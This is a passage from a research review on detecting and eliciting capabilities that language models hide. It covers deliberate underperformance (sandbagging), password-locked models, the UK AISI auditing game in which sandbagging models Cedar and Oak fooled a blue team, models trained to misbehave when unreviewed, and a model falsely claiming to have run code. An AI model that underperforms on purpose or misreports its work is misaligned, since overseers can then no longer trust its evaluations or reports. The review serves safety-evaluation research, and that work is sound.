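Demonstrators can also be too weak relative to attackers. The safety case template notes that a government might have a private collection of software flaws that would make better training data than the developer's. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody has examples to train on for entirely new kinds of attack.

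Developers can sometimes check whether a model has done a task that they cannot do themselves. Joe Carlsmith's *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* (2023) gives the example of a computer that its owner has no idea how to hack. Only a successful hacker could make it display a blue banana, so the owner can tell at once whether a model has succeeded. Carlsmith's hypothesis is that, with rare exceptions, existing training methods can get a model to do any task that it is capable of and that people can check, provided the model is not wildly superhuman. He was unsure whether this is true. In the hacking example, the owner cannot show the model a successful attempt, and reinforcement learning cannot reward success if the model never succeeds.

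A model that holds back in this way takes a risk, because it may not know which tasks people can demonstrate. If it fails a task they can demonstrate, they can train the failure away. Carlsmith points out that in this case the model's uncertainty, rather than the power of the training, prevents the sandbagging. Experiments so far also favour demonstrations over rewards. Greenblatt and colleagues found reinforcement learning somewhat less reliable at recovering hidden abilities, and Jang and colleagues built models on which reinforcement learning failed but good demonstrations succeeded.

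A different problem arises if graders cannot recognise good work, because training may then teach the copy to exploit their mistakes. Human experts can compensate by taking more time than the model, such as a week to judge or construct something that an AI agent produces in five minutes. Clymer therefore thinks the problem may become serious only when models are far better than people.

Training on human demonstrations can also make a copy lose strategies that suit it better, as the RE-Bench example showed. Some of these strategies, such as recognising the author of an anonymous account from their writing style, may be too hard for a hurried human tester to demonstrate. The copy's score would then be too low even if the original had always performed as well as it could.

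If the signal is good, the penalty could plausibly work, because "do not sandbag" is a simple rule. Refusals follow a similarly simple rule, and developers can remove them with very few examples. But good demonstrations are expensive, and a developer may have too few. If a model sandbags only rarely, the failures may affect the training signal too little for training to remove them. Clymer also considers a future model that learns a skill over a month of work, building on shorter periods of learning. If developers had no way to train such long-term learning directly, they could not use training to bring it out.

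### Training near the test or far from it

Training a copy on crosswords could bring out an ability the original was hiding, but it could also teach the copy a new one. Suppose the original really is bad at crosswords, and 10% is the best it can do. A copy trained on the other puzzles would still score 10%, while a copy trained on crosswords might learn to do them and reach 75%. The table has the same scores for an original that was hiding its ability, so we can't tell the two cases apart from these scores alone.

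Training the copy close to the test may teach it the skill, and training it far from the test may leave the skill hidden. The 75% score is an upper limit whether or not the original can do crosswords, but it is a very poor estimate if the original cannot. The 10% score is accurate if the original was doing its best and 50 points too low if it was not. A developer who wants an upper limit should therefore train close to the test and accept that the result may be much too high. If the developer wants an estimate instead, no distance from the test reliably avoids both errors.

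Training on tasks other than the tested one would work better if it removed sandbagging in general. *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* distinguishes a model's general decision to sandbag from its decision about a particular type of input. Good demonstrations on other puzzles might change the general decision, which would improve the copy's performance on crosswords too. But they might equally teach the copy to stop sandbagging only on the kinds of puzzle that appear in training.

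### What a safety margin can repair

A developer can allow for imperfect elicitation by acting before the copy's score reaches the level it considers dangerous. If that level is 80% and copies may fall up to 10 points short of the original's ability, the developer could add safeguards at 70%. The safety case template recommends such conservative thresholds in case outsiders have better elicitation techniques or training data. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models, includes "appropriate safety margins" in an outline for developers' safety frameworks that draws on the European Union's Code of Practice.

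A margin works when the shortfall is modest and the developer can roughly estimate its size. The developer might do this by hiding known abilities in several models and measuring how much of each ability the training recovers. It would still have to assume that naturally arising concealment is no harder to remove than the kind it created.

No sensible margin would cover the 50-point error on crosswords, because a developer that added 50 points to every score would treat almost every model as dangerous. A margin also can't help with a task that nobody thought to test. And it makes every decision more cautious, so if the training taught the copy new skills, the margin adds to a score that already overstates what the deployed model can do.

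Barnett and Thiergart criticise a related idea, the safety buffer, in which developers watch for milder abilities that they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. The two might appear together, or the gap might be too short for the next round of tests to catch. Adding a generous margin to today's score does not solve this problem, because the difficulty lies in forecasting future models.

### When a poor estimate is good enough

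An upper limit can be enough to make a decision even when it is far above what the original model can do. In the earlier example of 100 tasks, the copy solved 50 and the original could have solved 45 with the best possible prompt. If the danger level were 70%, the developer could rule out that danger without knowing that training had taught the copy 12 tasks. If the level were 48%, the same score would lead the developer to add safeguards that the original did not need. A low score from a well-trained copy is therefore more useful than a high one, provided the training left no important ability hidden.

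Some evidence suggests that altered copies can provide such limits. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a comparison of 5 attacks that change a model's input with 6 that tamper with the model itself. The success rate of the tampering attacks gave conservative estimates of how well input attacks outside the comparison would work. However, the researchers were testing methods for removing harmful abilities, so their result bears more on what people can extract from a model than on what a model might choose to conceal.

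A tuned copy is easier to defend as an upper limit on what people can get out of the deployed model by prompting it than on how the model will perform on inputs nobody foresaw. Barnett and Thiergart accept that a developer assessing misuse has to consider only what people could get out of a model, and that being able to fine-tune may give the developer an advantage over attackers who can't. That advantage depends on keeping the weights secure, and it doesn't help if the deployed model, acting on its own, uses an ability that testers failed to bring out.

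## Experiments on models with deliberately hidden abilities

Treating a copy's score as an upper limit on the original's ability assumes that fine-tuning brings out whatever the original can do. Developers can't check this on an ordinary model, because when a copy fails a task they have no independent record of whether the original could have done it. Some researchers have therefore hidden an ability in a model and then tried to recover it by fine-tuning. Because they know what the original can do, they can measure how far the copy's score falls short.

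### Password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues introduced the usual method of hiding an ability. They trained a strong model to give good answers when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. The resulting *password-locked model* looks weak to anyone who does not know the password, although the stronger ability is still in its weights.

The default password was the sentence "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" It gives no help with the task, so any improvement must come from an ability the model already has. The password therefore supplies the known value that real tests lack. Call the model's score without the password *L* and its score with the password *P*. If a tester who doesn't know the password fine-tunes a copy and it scores *C*, the share of the hidden ability that the tester has recovered is

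(*C* − *L*) / (*P* − *L*).

Suppose the model scores 20% without the password and 80% with it, and the copy scores 74%. The tester has recovered 54 of the 60 hidden points, or 90%. A result above 100% means that the copy scored higher than the model did with its password.

The password score is only a minimum for the best score that prompting could get from the original model, since a better prompt might exist. A copy that scores below this minimum certainly understates the original, but one that scores above it may or may not overstate the original. These experiments are therefore much better at detecting scores that are too low than scores that are too high.

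### Recovery from good and bad demonstrations

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four realistic tasks. They first trained each weak model to attempt the task, because in practice testers can usually get at least a poor attempt out of a model.

| Task | Model with the hidden ability | Weak model it imitated | Source of good demonstrations | Result of fine-tuning on them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
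| Writing code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Near-full recovery from very few |
| Mathematics | Deepseek-7B-Math | Pythia-1B | GPT-4 | Near-full recovery from very few |
| Explaining faults in code | Deepseek-7B-Coder | Pythia-1B | Reference explanations | Fast improvement, then a clear shortfall |
| Multiple-choice exam questions | Mistral-7B | Pythia-7B | Answer key | Near-full recovery from a few hundred |

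On the tasks with long answers, one demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations worked little better than four. A model can hardly learn to write code from one example program, so the training must mostly have revealed an ability the model already had. The multiple-choice questions required far more demonstrations, probably because each answer is a single letter, which contains little information and is easy to memorise.

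On the code-explanation task, the copy's score levelled off well below the password score, no matter how many demonstrations the copy received. The strong model had learned this task by reinforcement learning, and its explanations had become better than the reference explanations. When the researchers trained copies on the strong model's explanations instead of the reference ones, the gap almost closed. A developer testing an unknown model would not have those explanations and would have no sign that the copy's score was too low.

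Worse demonstrations caused larger errors. Greenblatt and colleagues trained copies on answers from Llama 7B, a weaker model. The copies outperformed Llama 7B but often remained far below what the locked models could do with the password, and more demonstrations did not help. The researchers thought this weakened the conclusions of Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, in which the company fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

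Training a model on one area of mathematics also recovered its hidden abilities in the others, usually even when each area had its own password. This seems to answer Clymer's worry that a copy might keep sandbagging on tasks it wasn't trained on. But the researchers had locked these models across all the subjects, and later experiments with a more selective lock had different results.

### Grading without demonstrations

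For some dangerous tasks, testers can recognise a good answer but can't write one. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by giving the locked models no feedback except whether each answer was right or wrong. In one version, the model wrote 640 answers in each round, and the researchers trained it on the best 64 before the next round. After up to 50 rounds, this recovered most of the hidden performance in writing code and explaining faults.

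Reinforcement learning recovered the hidden ability only if the locked model sometimes gave a right answer on its own. A model locked to imitate Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics, rarely produced a correct solution to reward, so it recovered less of its ability. A model locked to produce random text recovered none. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often helped, because the model then succeeded often enough for reinforcement learning to work.

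Even this may be too optimistic, because the researchers had trained the weak models to imitate the strong ones. That left some traces of good work that reinforcement learning could build on, and a real model hiding an ability might leave none. Jang and colleagues built models that resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks while keeping their performance on unrelated ones.

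### Fine-tuning compared with other methods

*The Elicitation Game* (2025), by Felix Hofstätter and colleagues, compared fine-tuning with prompting and activation steering, which both leave the model's weights unchanged. In activation steering, testers change the signals inside the network while it runs. The researchers used password-locked models, some of which they had trained further to make the hidden ability harder to recover.

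According to the summary in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could both recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions, but steering failed. Only fine-tuning worked on code-writing tasks. Hofstätter and colleagues therefore recommended fine-tuning.

Le and colleagues then locked eleven models of their own, with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights. Fine-tuning recovered between 90% and 103% of the hidden performance on school science questions. Steering did as well when they set an internal signal to exactly the value it has when the model answers honestly. Earlier attempts had only pushed the signal towards that value. Their locks worked like a switch. In one model they examined closely, accuracy stayed low until the signal was more than halfway to the honest value, then rose sharply.

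However, to find the honest value, they needed examples of the model answering honestly, which they got by using the password. Without the password, the method recovered only about 28% of a hidden ability to answer questions about hazardous subjects. A developer that suspects a model of sandbagging doesn't have a password, so fine-tuning is more practical because it needs good answers from any source rather than honest behaviour from the suspect model.

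Fine-tuning can still fail to recover the hidden abilities of a password-locked model. When Le and colleagues hardened a lock using the same method as Hofstätter's group, fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the hidden performance. With the password, the model scored within four percentage points of its unlocked level, which shows that it still had the ability.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) compares two kinds of fine-tuning with putting five worked examples in the prompt. It tests these methods on four of the models that Hofstätter's group had released.

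| Model | Better of two kinds of fine-tuning | Five examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Password-locked, base version | 39% | 58% |
| Password-locked, assistant version | 21% | 51% |
| Hardened, base version | 58% | 27% |
| Hardened, assistant version | 34% | 28% |

On both ordinary password-locked models, the original with a good prompt beat its tuned copy, by 19 points on one and 30 on the other. A developer who took the copy's score as an upper limit would have underestimated a model that five examples could unlock. On the hardened models, the tuned copy scored higher, so neither prompting nor fine-tuning is a safe substitute for the other. Testers can guard against this particular error by trying both and using the higher score.

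The demonstrations may explain why these figures seem to contradict those of Le and colleagues. The released models hide knowledge about weapons and other hazards. In their main experiments, Niyigaba and colleagues used only a few demonstrations, drawn from a general-knowledge exam. If they did the same here, they trained the copies on one test and scored them on another. The fine-tuning results also typically varied by ten points or more between runs on three of the four models.

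Multiple-choice scores can also mislead testers into thinking that a hidden ability has returned when the model still couldn't use it to help anyone. Le and colleagues' steering method appeared to recover 89% of a hardened model's hidden performance, judging by which answer letter the model preferred. But when they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the real recovery was about 35%.

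### The auditing games

In all these experiments, the researchers knew which models were hiding abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a study led by UK AISI, was more realistic. A red team prepared five models, and a blue team had to work out which were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the red team had made them.

Two of the models were sandbagging. The red team had built both from Llama-3.3-70B, a model with published weights, and trained them to imitate the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B unless the prompt contained a trigger. Cedar underperformed on a wide range of tests, although the red team had trained it to underperform on other material, not on those tests. Oak underperformed only on a set of hacking exercises.

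The other three models were benign. The red team had built them from different original models and added oddities to mislead the blue team. Baobab used too many double negatives, Maple sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning, and Yew was Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that only made it look bigger.

In the first phase, the blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal states. It correctly classified only one of the five models, Oak, which was hiding abilities. It suspected all three benign models and declared only Cedar fit to deploy, although Cedar was also hiding abilities. Cedar's mistakes looked natural because it had learned them from a real weaker model.

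In the second phase, the blue team had another 80 person-hours and could fine-tune. For each test it tried, it picked a problem that the suspect model had struggled with and took one correct solution from a stronger model, Claude Opus. It trained a copy of the suspect model repeatedly on that solution and kept the version with the best test score. Cedar's copies improved most on the tests where Cedar had been holding back most, and they always scored above Cedar's password score. The blue team raised its estimate of the chance that Cedar was sandbagging from 25% to 96%.

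But fine-tuning also led the blue team to wrongly clear Oak. The team had no time to train a copy on the hacking exercises, so it trained copies on other tests and checked whether their hacking scores rose. When they didn't, the team lowered its estimate of the probability that Oak was hiding abilities from 93% to 49%. After the game, the researchers trained a copy of Oak on one solved hacking exercise, and its score rose by about 35 percentage points. The blue team's final answers were correct for two of the five models, Cedar and Maple.

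The three kinds of training that the researchers tried had very different effects:

| Training given to the copy | Cedar, which sandbagged broadly | Oak, which sandbagged only on hacking |
|---|---|---|
| One solution to a problem from the same test | Full recovery | Full recovery |
| One solution to a problem from a different test | Large gains in most cases | Almost no gain on hacking |
| Compliance with harmful requests | No recovery | No recovery |

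Oak is a real case of the problem in the crossword example. A copy of Oak trained on a reasoning test scored seven points higher on that test but did not improve on the hacking exercises. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that training a model on one subject easily recovered its hidden abilities in others, but their models' abilities were hidden in all the subjects.

### What a helpful-only copy can leave hidden

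The last row of the table is the most relevant to common practice because it describes the training used to make a helpful-only copy. The blue team's training reduced refusals almost to zero, but scores on the capability tests did not rise, and most fell. Further attempts after the game, with different training settings, did no better.

Cedar and Oak answered the test questions badly instead of refusing them. A helpful-only copy has learned to stop refusing, but it can still underperform on the same selected tasks. Because the copy would attempt every task, a developer who saw it score poorly could easily conclude, wrongly, that the original lacked the ability.

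Earlier researchers, including Hofstätter's group, sometimes recovered hidden abilities by training models not to refuse requests. Taylor and co-authors point out that this earlier work often used training requests much closer to the test questions. If that explains the difference in results, the topics used to train a helpful-only copy matter. A copy trained to give detailed answers to dangerous biology questions might regain its hidden biology abilities while its hacking abilities stay hidden.

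Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train copies on tasks like those in the test, but acknowledge that this is sometimes impractical. Reasoning models often develop their own style of working, which demonstrations from another model could disrupt. For open-ended work such as research, there may be no reference answer to demonstrate.

### Gains in models that were hiding nothing

Single demonstrations also improved some of the benign models. Baobab gained ten points on a set of difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to accuse it of sandbagging. Llama-3.1-8B, the team's trusted comparison model, gained ten points on part of a reasoning test. Since benign models could gain this much, a similar gain in a suspect model was only weak evidence of sandbagging.

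Some of these gains clearly came from learning something new. In a test of noughts and crosses, most copies scored close to 100% after one demonstration. Their opponent always played the same way, so a copy could win by repeating the moves it had seen. Other gains may have come from ordinary abilities that earlier prompts had not brought out.

Oak is the clearest example of a tuned copy exceeding the known value. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking exercises by 13 points, while tuning raised it by about 35. The demonstration might have taught the copy something, or the password might not have brought out everything Oak could do. The researchers also chose the best version of each copy by its score on the test itself, which tends to favor lucky results. It is impossible to tell from the scores how much each of these contributed, and separating revealed abilities from taught ones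 takes other kinds of measurement.

### Planted and natural shortfalls

The main doubt about all these experiments is whether a shortfall that researchers train into a model behaves like one the model develops on its own. A password-locked model follows a simple trained rule, often learned shortly before testing. Greenblatt and colleagues noticed that such rules can be fragile. On two of their four tasks, even training a locked model on the *weak* model's answers slightly improved its performance, although those answers were no better than the ones it was already producing.

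More deeply embedded locks are harder to remove. In a small-scale experiment with artificial functions, the same researchers found that models that had learned the lock during their original training needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that had acquired it afterwards. Even so, a small amount of data was enough to unlock them.

The strong ability may also be unusually easy to reach in a locked model, because its makers have just trained it to perform the task well whenever the password appears. An ability that a model has never needed to use might take many more demonstrations to bring out. Greenblatt and colleagues therefore consider their results more informative about deliberate sandbagging than about abilities that testers miss by accident.

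Le and colleagues found direct evidence that underperformance can work differently inside a model depending on its cause. They compared models that underperformed because a prompt told them to with models that underperformed because of fine-tuning. The internal signals were almost unrelated, and a steering correction derived from the prompted models recovered about 0% of the shortfall in the fine-tuned ones. Correcting the shortfall by fine-tuning doesn't depend on finding the right signal, so it may carry over better between the two kinds of model. Still, the two groups had equally low scores but needed different corrections, which is a failure of construct validity.

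A model that decided for itself to sandbag might also adapt, performing well only on tasks that looked like training. Taylor and colleagues warn that their locked models may be easier to unlock than such a model. They add that a model that chose to sandbag might be easier to catch, because it would have to reason about when and how to underperform, and testers might be able to read that reasoning. Cedar and Oak did not need to reason this way, because the red team had trained them directly to underperform.

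## Telling revealed abilities from newly taught ones

A copy's score can also be too high. With Oak, it was impossible to tell from the scores how much of the copy's gain on the hacking exercises was new learning. This distinction affects how a developer should respond, because a user with little data or skill may be able to bring out an ability the deployed model already has, while a user who can't train the model is much less likely to get an ability that training has to supply.

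Most attempts to separate the two cases assume that revealing an ability takes less training than teaching it, but they measure the amount of training in different ways.

### Counting the information absorbed

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) measures a model's loss in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of *p*, its loss on that question is −log₂ *p*. A model guessing among four options gives each a probability of one quarter, so its loss is 2 bits. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 87% has a loss of 0.2 bits.

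Suppose a developer trains a copy on *n* questions, one at a time, and records its loss on each question just before it learns from that question. Call these losses *ℓ*₁ to *ℓ*ₙ, and call the finished copy's average loss on new test questions *L*. The *excess description length* is

(*ℓ*₁ + *ℓ*₂ + … + *ℓ*ₙ) − *n* × *L*.

The name comes from a data compression problem in which two people have the same model and the same list of questions, but only one has the answers and wants to send them to the other. The less the model expects an answer, the more bits it takes to send. If both people train their models on each answer as it arrives, the message is as long as the sum in brackets. The finished model would need *n* × *L* bits to encode the same number of new answers. The difference is the information that the model took from the training answers and can use on other questions.

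Two invented models are each trained on 1,000 four-option questions. Both start with a loss of 2 bits per question and finish with a loss of 0.2, so their scores match both before and after training. Model A drops to 0.2 after three questions. Its losses add up to 3 × 2 + 997 × 0.2 = 205.4 bits, and subtracting the final loss over all 1,000 questions (1,000 × 0.2 = 200) shows that it absorbs 5.4 bits. Model B's loss falls steadily over all 1,000 questions and averages about 1.1 bits, so it absorbs about 1,100 − 200 = 900 bits.

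Model A absorbed about as much information as it takes to pick one of 42 possibilities. This makes sense if it could already answer the questions in several ways and training only had to select the one the developer wanted. Model B needed far more information, which suggests that it was learning the subject.

The total can mislead if training has barely started, because a model absorbs nothing until it begins to learn. The table shows what each model would have absorbed if the developer had stopped training earlier.

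| Training questions | Model A, total bits | Model A, bits per question | Model B, total bits | Model B, bits per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.4 | 0.54 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 5.4 | 0.054 | 9 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 5.4 | 0.0054 | 900 | 0.9 |

After ten questions, model B has absorbed less than model A, but its answers have hardly improved. Donoway and colleagues therefore also look at how the figure per question changes as the training set grows. The figure falls from the start when training reveals an ability, because extra examples add little. It can rise at first when training teaches an ability, for example if the task has many parts and the model can't handle new questions until it has seen most of those parts.

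*Bits That Count* (2026) reports experiments with this measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Models needed orders of magnitude less information to show an ability they already had than to learn a new one to a comparable level. Sometimes a single example was enough to reveal an existing ability, as it often was for the password-locked models.

In the most persuasive experiment, as Donoway and colleagues summarise it, the researchers taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication, before training it on the target task. This cut the information needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100, and the pattern then looked like revealing an ability instead of teaching one. In another test, they shuffled the answers so that the model could only memorise the training set. The measure fell almost to zero, as it should, because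 memorised answers don't help with new questions.

A small number of bits doesn't prove that the original model had the ability, because a newly taught skill can be very simple, like winning at noughts and crosses in the auditing game. The measure also counts information about how to format an answer, which models pick up quickly, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer.

Averaging can also hide a newly taught dangerous ability. A rule that applies to only 1% of the test questions adds about a hundredth as much to the average improvement as one that applies to all of them, so a copy could learn a rare but crucial step in making a weapon and the average would barely change. The measure also depends on the training method, and so far the theory covers only supervised fine-tuning.

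### Training only some of the weights

If revealing an ability takes little information, adjusting a few weights should be enough to reveal it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) tested how few are needed. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters, out of the billions in a typical model, recovered up to half of the performance gap between the untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands of parameters. Recovery reached half only in the most favourable cases. Some of the early recovery may also come from better formatting, because the gap includes everything that full fine-tuning improves.

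Developers often fine-tune a large model by adding a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, and training only those. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) use partial training to look for behaviours that a model shows only in unusual circumstances. They train one copy on blatant examples of a behaviour but update only a random fraction of its trainable weights. They divide this copy's score for the behaviour by the score of a second copy with all of those weights trained. If the model already has the behaviour, training a small fraction of those weights should bring the first copy's score close to the second's.

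They first tried this on five versions of Qwen3-8B, a model whose weights Alibaba has published. They had trained each version to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review the answers. One version, for example, stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten attacks meant to bring out the misbehaviour worked about as often on control models as on these five, but training 5% of the weights distinguished each of the five from its control.

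The method also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claims to have run code that it has not run. Using a large automated search, other researchers had found prompts that trigger this, but none that made the model lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Kane and colleagues trained copies on each of the three behaviours. With 5% of the adapter, the copy trained to make false claims about running code reached 0.64 of its full score, while those trained on the other two behaviours reached 0.00. With the whole adapter, copies learned all three behaviours and the difference disappeared.

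A developer who wants an upper limit on a model's capabilities trains the copy as thoroughly as possible, but thorough training erases the evidence of what the original could already do. The developer would need separate, deliberately limited training runs to investigate that.

These experiments measured behaviours rather than dangerous skills. Any competent language model can write an angry sentence, so the experiments tested how readily it would. Troubleshooting the production of a virus requires knowledge that a model may lack, and the same fractions of the adapter may not separate models with that knowledge from models without it. Behaviours also differ in how hard they are to learn. All five Qwen3-8B models struggled to learn laziness from partial training, including the one that was already lazy when unsupervised. Kane and colleagues did not compare their method with others in a realistic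 audit.

### Rewarding answers at random

In all of these methods, the copy sees examples of what the developer wants, so the examples may teach it new abilities. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by giving the model no information about which answers are right. It builds on a puzzling earlier finding that reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards are random.

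Mao and colleagues define a model's *reachability* as the highest average score it could attain when trained from its current weights with a fixed budget and a specified set of methods. This resembles the fine-tuning ceiling, but the definition includes the budget and methods. Models with the same score can differ greatly in reachability. The researchers studied checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved at different points in its original training, from OLMo, a family of open models. Two checkpoints each scored 3.5% on the same arithmetic problems. After further training with rewards for correct answers, the best run from one reached 8.5%, while the best run from the other reached 55%.

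That comparison doesn't show that the second checkpoint already had the ability, because rewarding correct answers can teach it. Random rewards provide a better test. Something like a coin toss decides whether training reinforces each answer, regardless of the question or what the model wrote, so the model can't learn from the rewards which answers are correct.

The model may still improve, because some of the tosses reinforce useful habits it already has. The prompt matters too. In one test, the researchers replaced the mathematics questions with random text. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to as high as 68.5% in some runs. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

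The best runs make random rewards look more powerful than they usually are. Picking the best run also requires the answer key, which brings back the information that the method is meant to exclude. The averages are a better guide:

- An early checkpoint gained less than one point on average, whether the rewards were correct or random.
- A checkpoint from the end of general pre-training started at 2.5%. It gained 79.5 points with correct rewards but only 4.3 with random ones.
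- A checkpoint from slightly later, after the developers had switched to more specialised training data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points with random rewards. Four of its eight runs, which finished between 59% and 77.5%, produced most of this gain.

Even the last result was unusual. Across twelve checkpoints from the specialised stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than ten points.

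A large average gain from random rewards is therefore good evidence that the model already had most of what it needed. The lack of a gain is much weaker evidence that the ability was missing. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training might have learned arithmetic from the correct rewards, or it might already have had the ability in a form that random rewards could not bring out.

### What changes inside the network

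Researchers can also examine how a fine-tuned copy produces its answers. If it uses the same internal mechanism as the original, the case for construct validity is stronger. *The Unembedding Bottleneck* describes an especially clear case of a revealed ability. Language models that miscounted small numbers of items had computed the right count internally, but the last step of the network, which turns internal signals into words, failed to output it. A small correction to that step raised counting accuracy by up to 80%.

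Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, found something similar in small artificial models whose abilities they had chosen. For example, they could take a model that counted one letter in a string and fine-tune it to count another. If the training strings always had a fixed number more of the second letter than the first, the model could get the right answer by counting the first letter and adding that number. They call a thin addition like this to an existing ability a *wrapper*. Removing a few weights or neurons, or training the model a little further, could bring the old ability back.

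This supports the view that fine-tuning mostly redirects abilities a model already has. But the finding covers only cases where the model starts with an ability relevant to the new task.

Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, tested a full language model, Llama-7B, on a simple task. The model reads which object is in each of seven boxes, then completes a sentence about one of the boxes. Llama-7B was right 66% of the time. Two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic were right 82% of the time, although neither had been trained on the box task.

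The researchers looked for the *circuit* behind this ability, the small set of components that produces it. In Llama-7B they found 72 attention heads, which move information from one part of the text to another. They then switched off all the other heads in the two fine-tuned models. With only those 72 heads active, one model scored 73% and the other 72%, at least 88% of each model's full performance. The original circuit was still present after fine-tuning and worked better than before.

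It accounted for only part of the improvement, however, adding six or seven points to the original model's 66%. The remaining nine or ten points needed other components. When Prakash and colleagues searched the fine-tuned models again, they found circuits of about 175 heads that roughly contained the original 72, so fine-tuning had both strengthened the existing mechanism and added to it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, object that earlier studies chose tasks that the models could already do fairly well. They instead fine-tuned models on arithmetic tasks that the models initially did poorly. The components in each circuit stayed much the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as much as the components. They conclude that fine-tuning forms a new circuit, largely by rewiring existing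 parts.

Rewiring counts as revealing an ability, rather than teaching it, if a prompt could have produced the same connections in the original model. Circuit studies don't test this, though they can show that an ability was in place before training, as with the counting models. Finding many changes does not prove that the original model lacked the ability. So far, researchers have mostly studied circuits in small models for simple tasks, which are much simpler than planning a cyberattack.

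### Whether reinforcement learning extends a model's range

Reinforcement learning can only reward attempts that the model makes, so researchers test whether it can teach anything new. They do this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem. The measure *pass@k* is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. If a model has a probability *p* of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time therefore has a 73% chance of solving it within 64 attempts.

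Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after this kind of training on mathematics, code and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. The researchers also read the original's solutions to 25 of the hardest problems it had solved in another test, and found at least one with sound reasoning for 24 of them, so lucky guesses don't explain the result.

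Later work found the same pattern in short training runs. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after training. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), an untrained model wrote most of each solution, but the trained model chose the word fragment at the roughly 4% of points where the two models' top choices differed. This recovered 90.5% of the improvement from training. However, knowing what to choose at those few critical points may be a large part of the ability.

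Other experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model new methods. ProRL, a 2025 study, argued that prolonged training lets a model solve some problems that the original model can't solve even with extensive sampling. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, tested the idea on an artificial task where they could check every step. They trained a small model to rewrite strings of letters one rule at a time, and then rewarded it only for reaching the right final letter. The model first got better at applying single rules, then began to combine several rules into one valid step and reuse these shortcuts. Before the reinforcement learning, it solved none of the problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts, but afterward it could solve them reliably within 16.

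The hardest problems were hard because solving them one rule at a time would exceed the length allowed for an answer. With a higher limit, the original model might have solved some of them that way. *What Outcome RL Buys* (2026) raises the same problem with ordinary scores, which combine finishing within the limit with getting the answer right. It therefore counts a gain as new knowledge only if the original model finishes all eight attempts at a problem and gets every one wrong. By this stricter test, reinforcement learning rarely extended what a model could solve.

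Training might be more likely to teach new abilities on tasks that involve tools, because the model has to use the result of one step to choose the next. *KARL* (2026) reports that a search agent did better with two attempts after training than it did with sixteen before. But sixteen is far fewer than the hundreds of attempts Yue and colleagues allowed.

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested a model before and after reinforcement learning, with 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that required two searches in sequence. The original model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, including five that the original had missed. The trained model missed one that the original had solved. Zhai and colleagues call this small gain a real expansion. However, on 100 mathematics problems that the training did not cover, each model solved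 three that the other missed, so a difference of a few problems may come partly from chance.

Supervised fine-tuning had the opposite effect in the same study. After training on correct demonstrations of the same practice questions, the model solved only 73 of the 100 two-search questions. But Yue and colleagues found that a model can learn new ways of reasoning by training on a stronger model's solutions. Demonstrations can widen or narrow the range of problems a copy can solve, depending on who wrote them and how well they suit the copy.

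The original model's earlier training also matters. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning to models that were still in pre-training, and found that it improved results with 32 attempts as well as with one. The paper suggests that reinforcement learning adds less when a model has already seen worked solutions to the same questions.

The evidence suggests that short reinforcement learning on problems with a single answer mostly makes existing abilities more reliable. A copy trained for a long time, or on a stronger model's solutions, is more likely to have gained new abilities.

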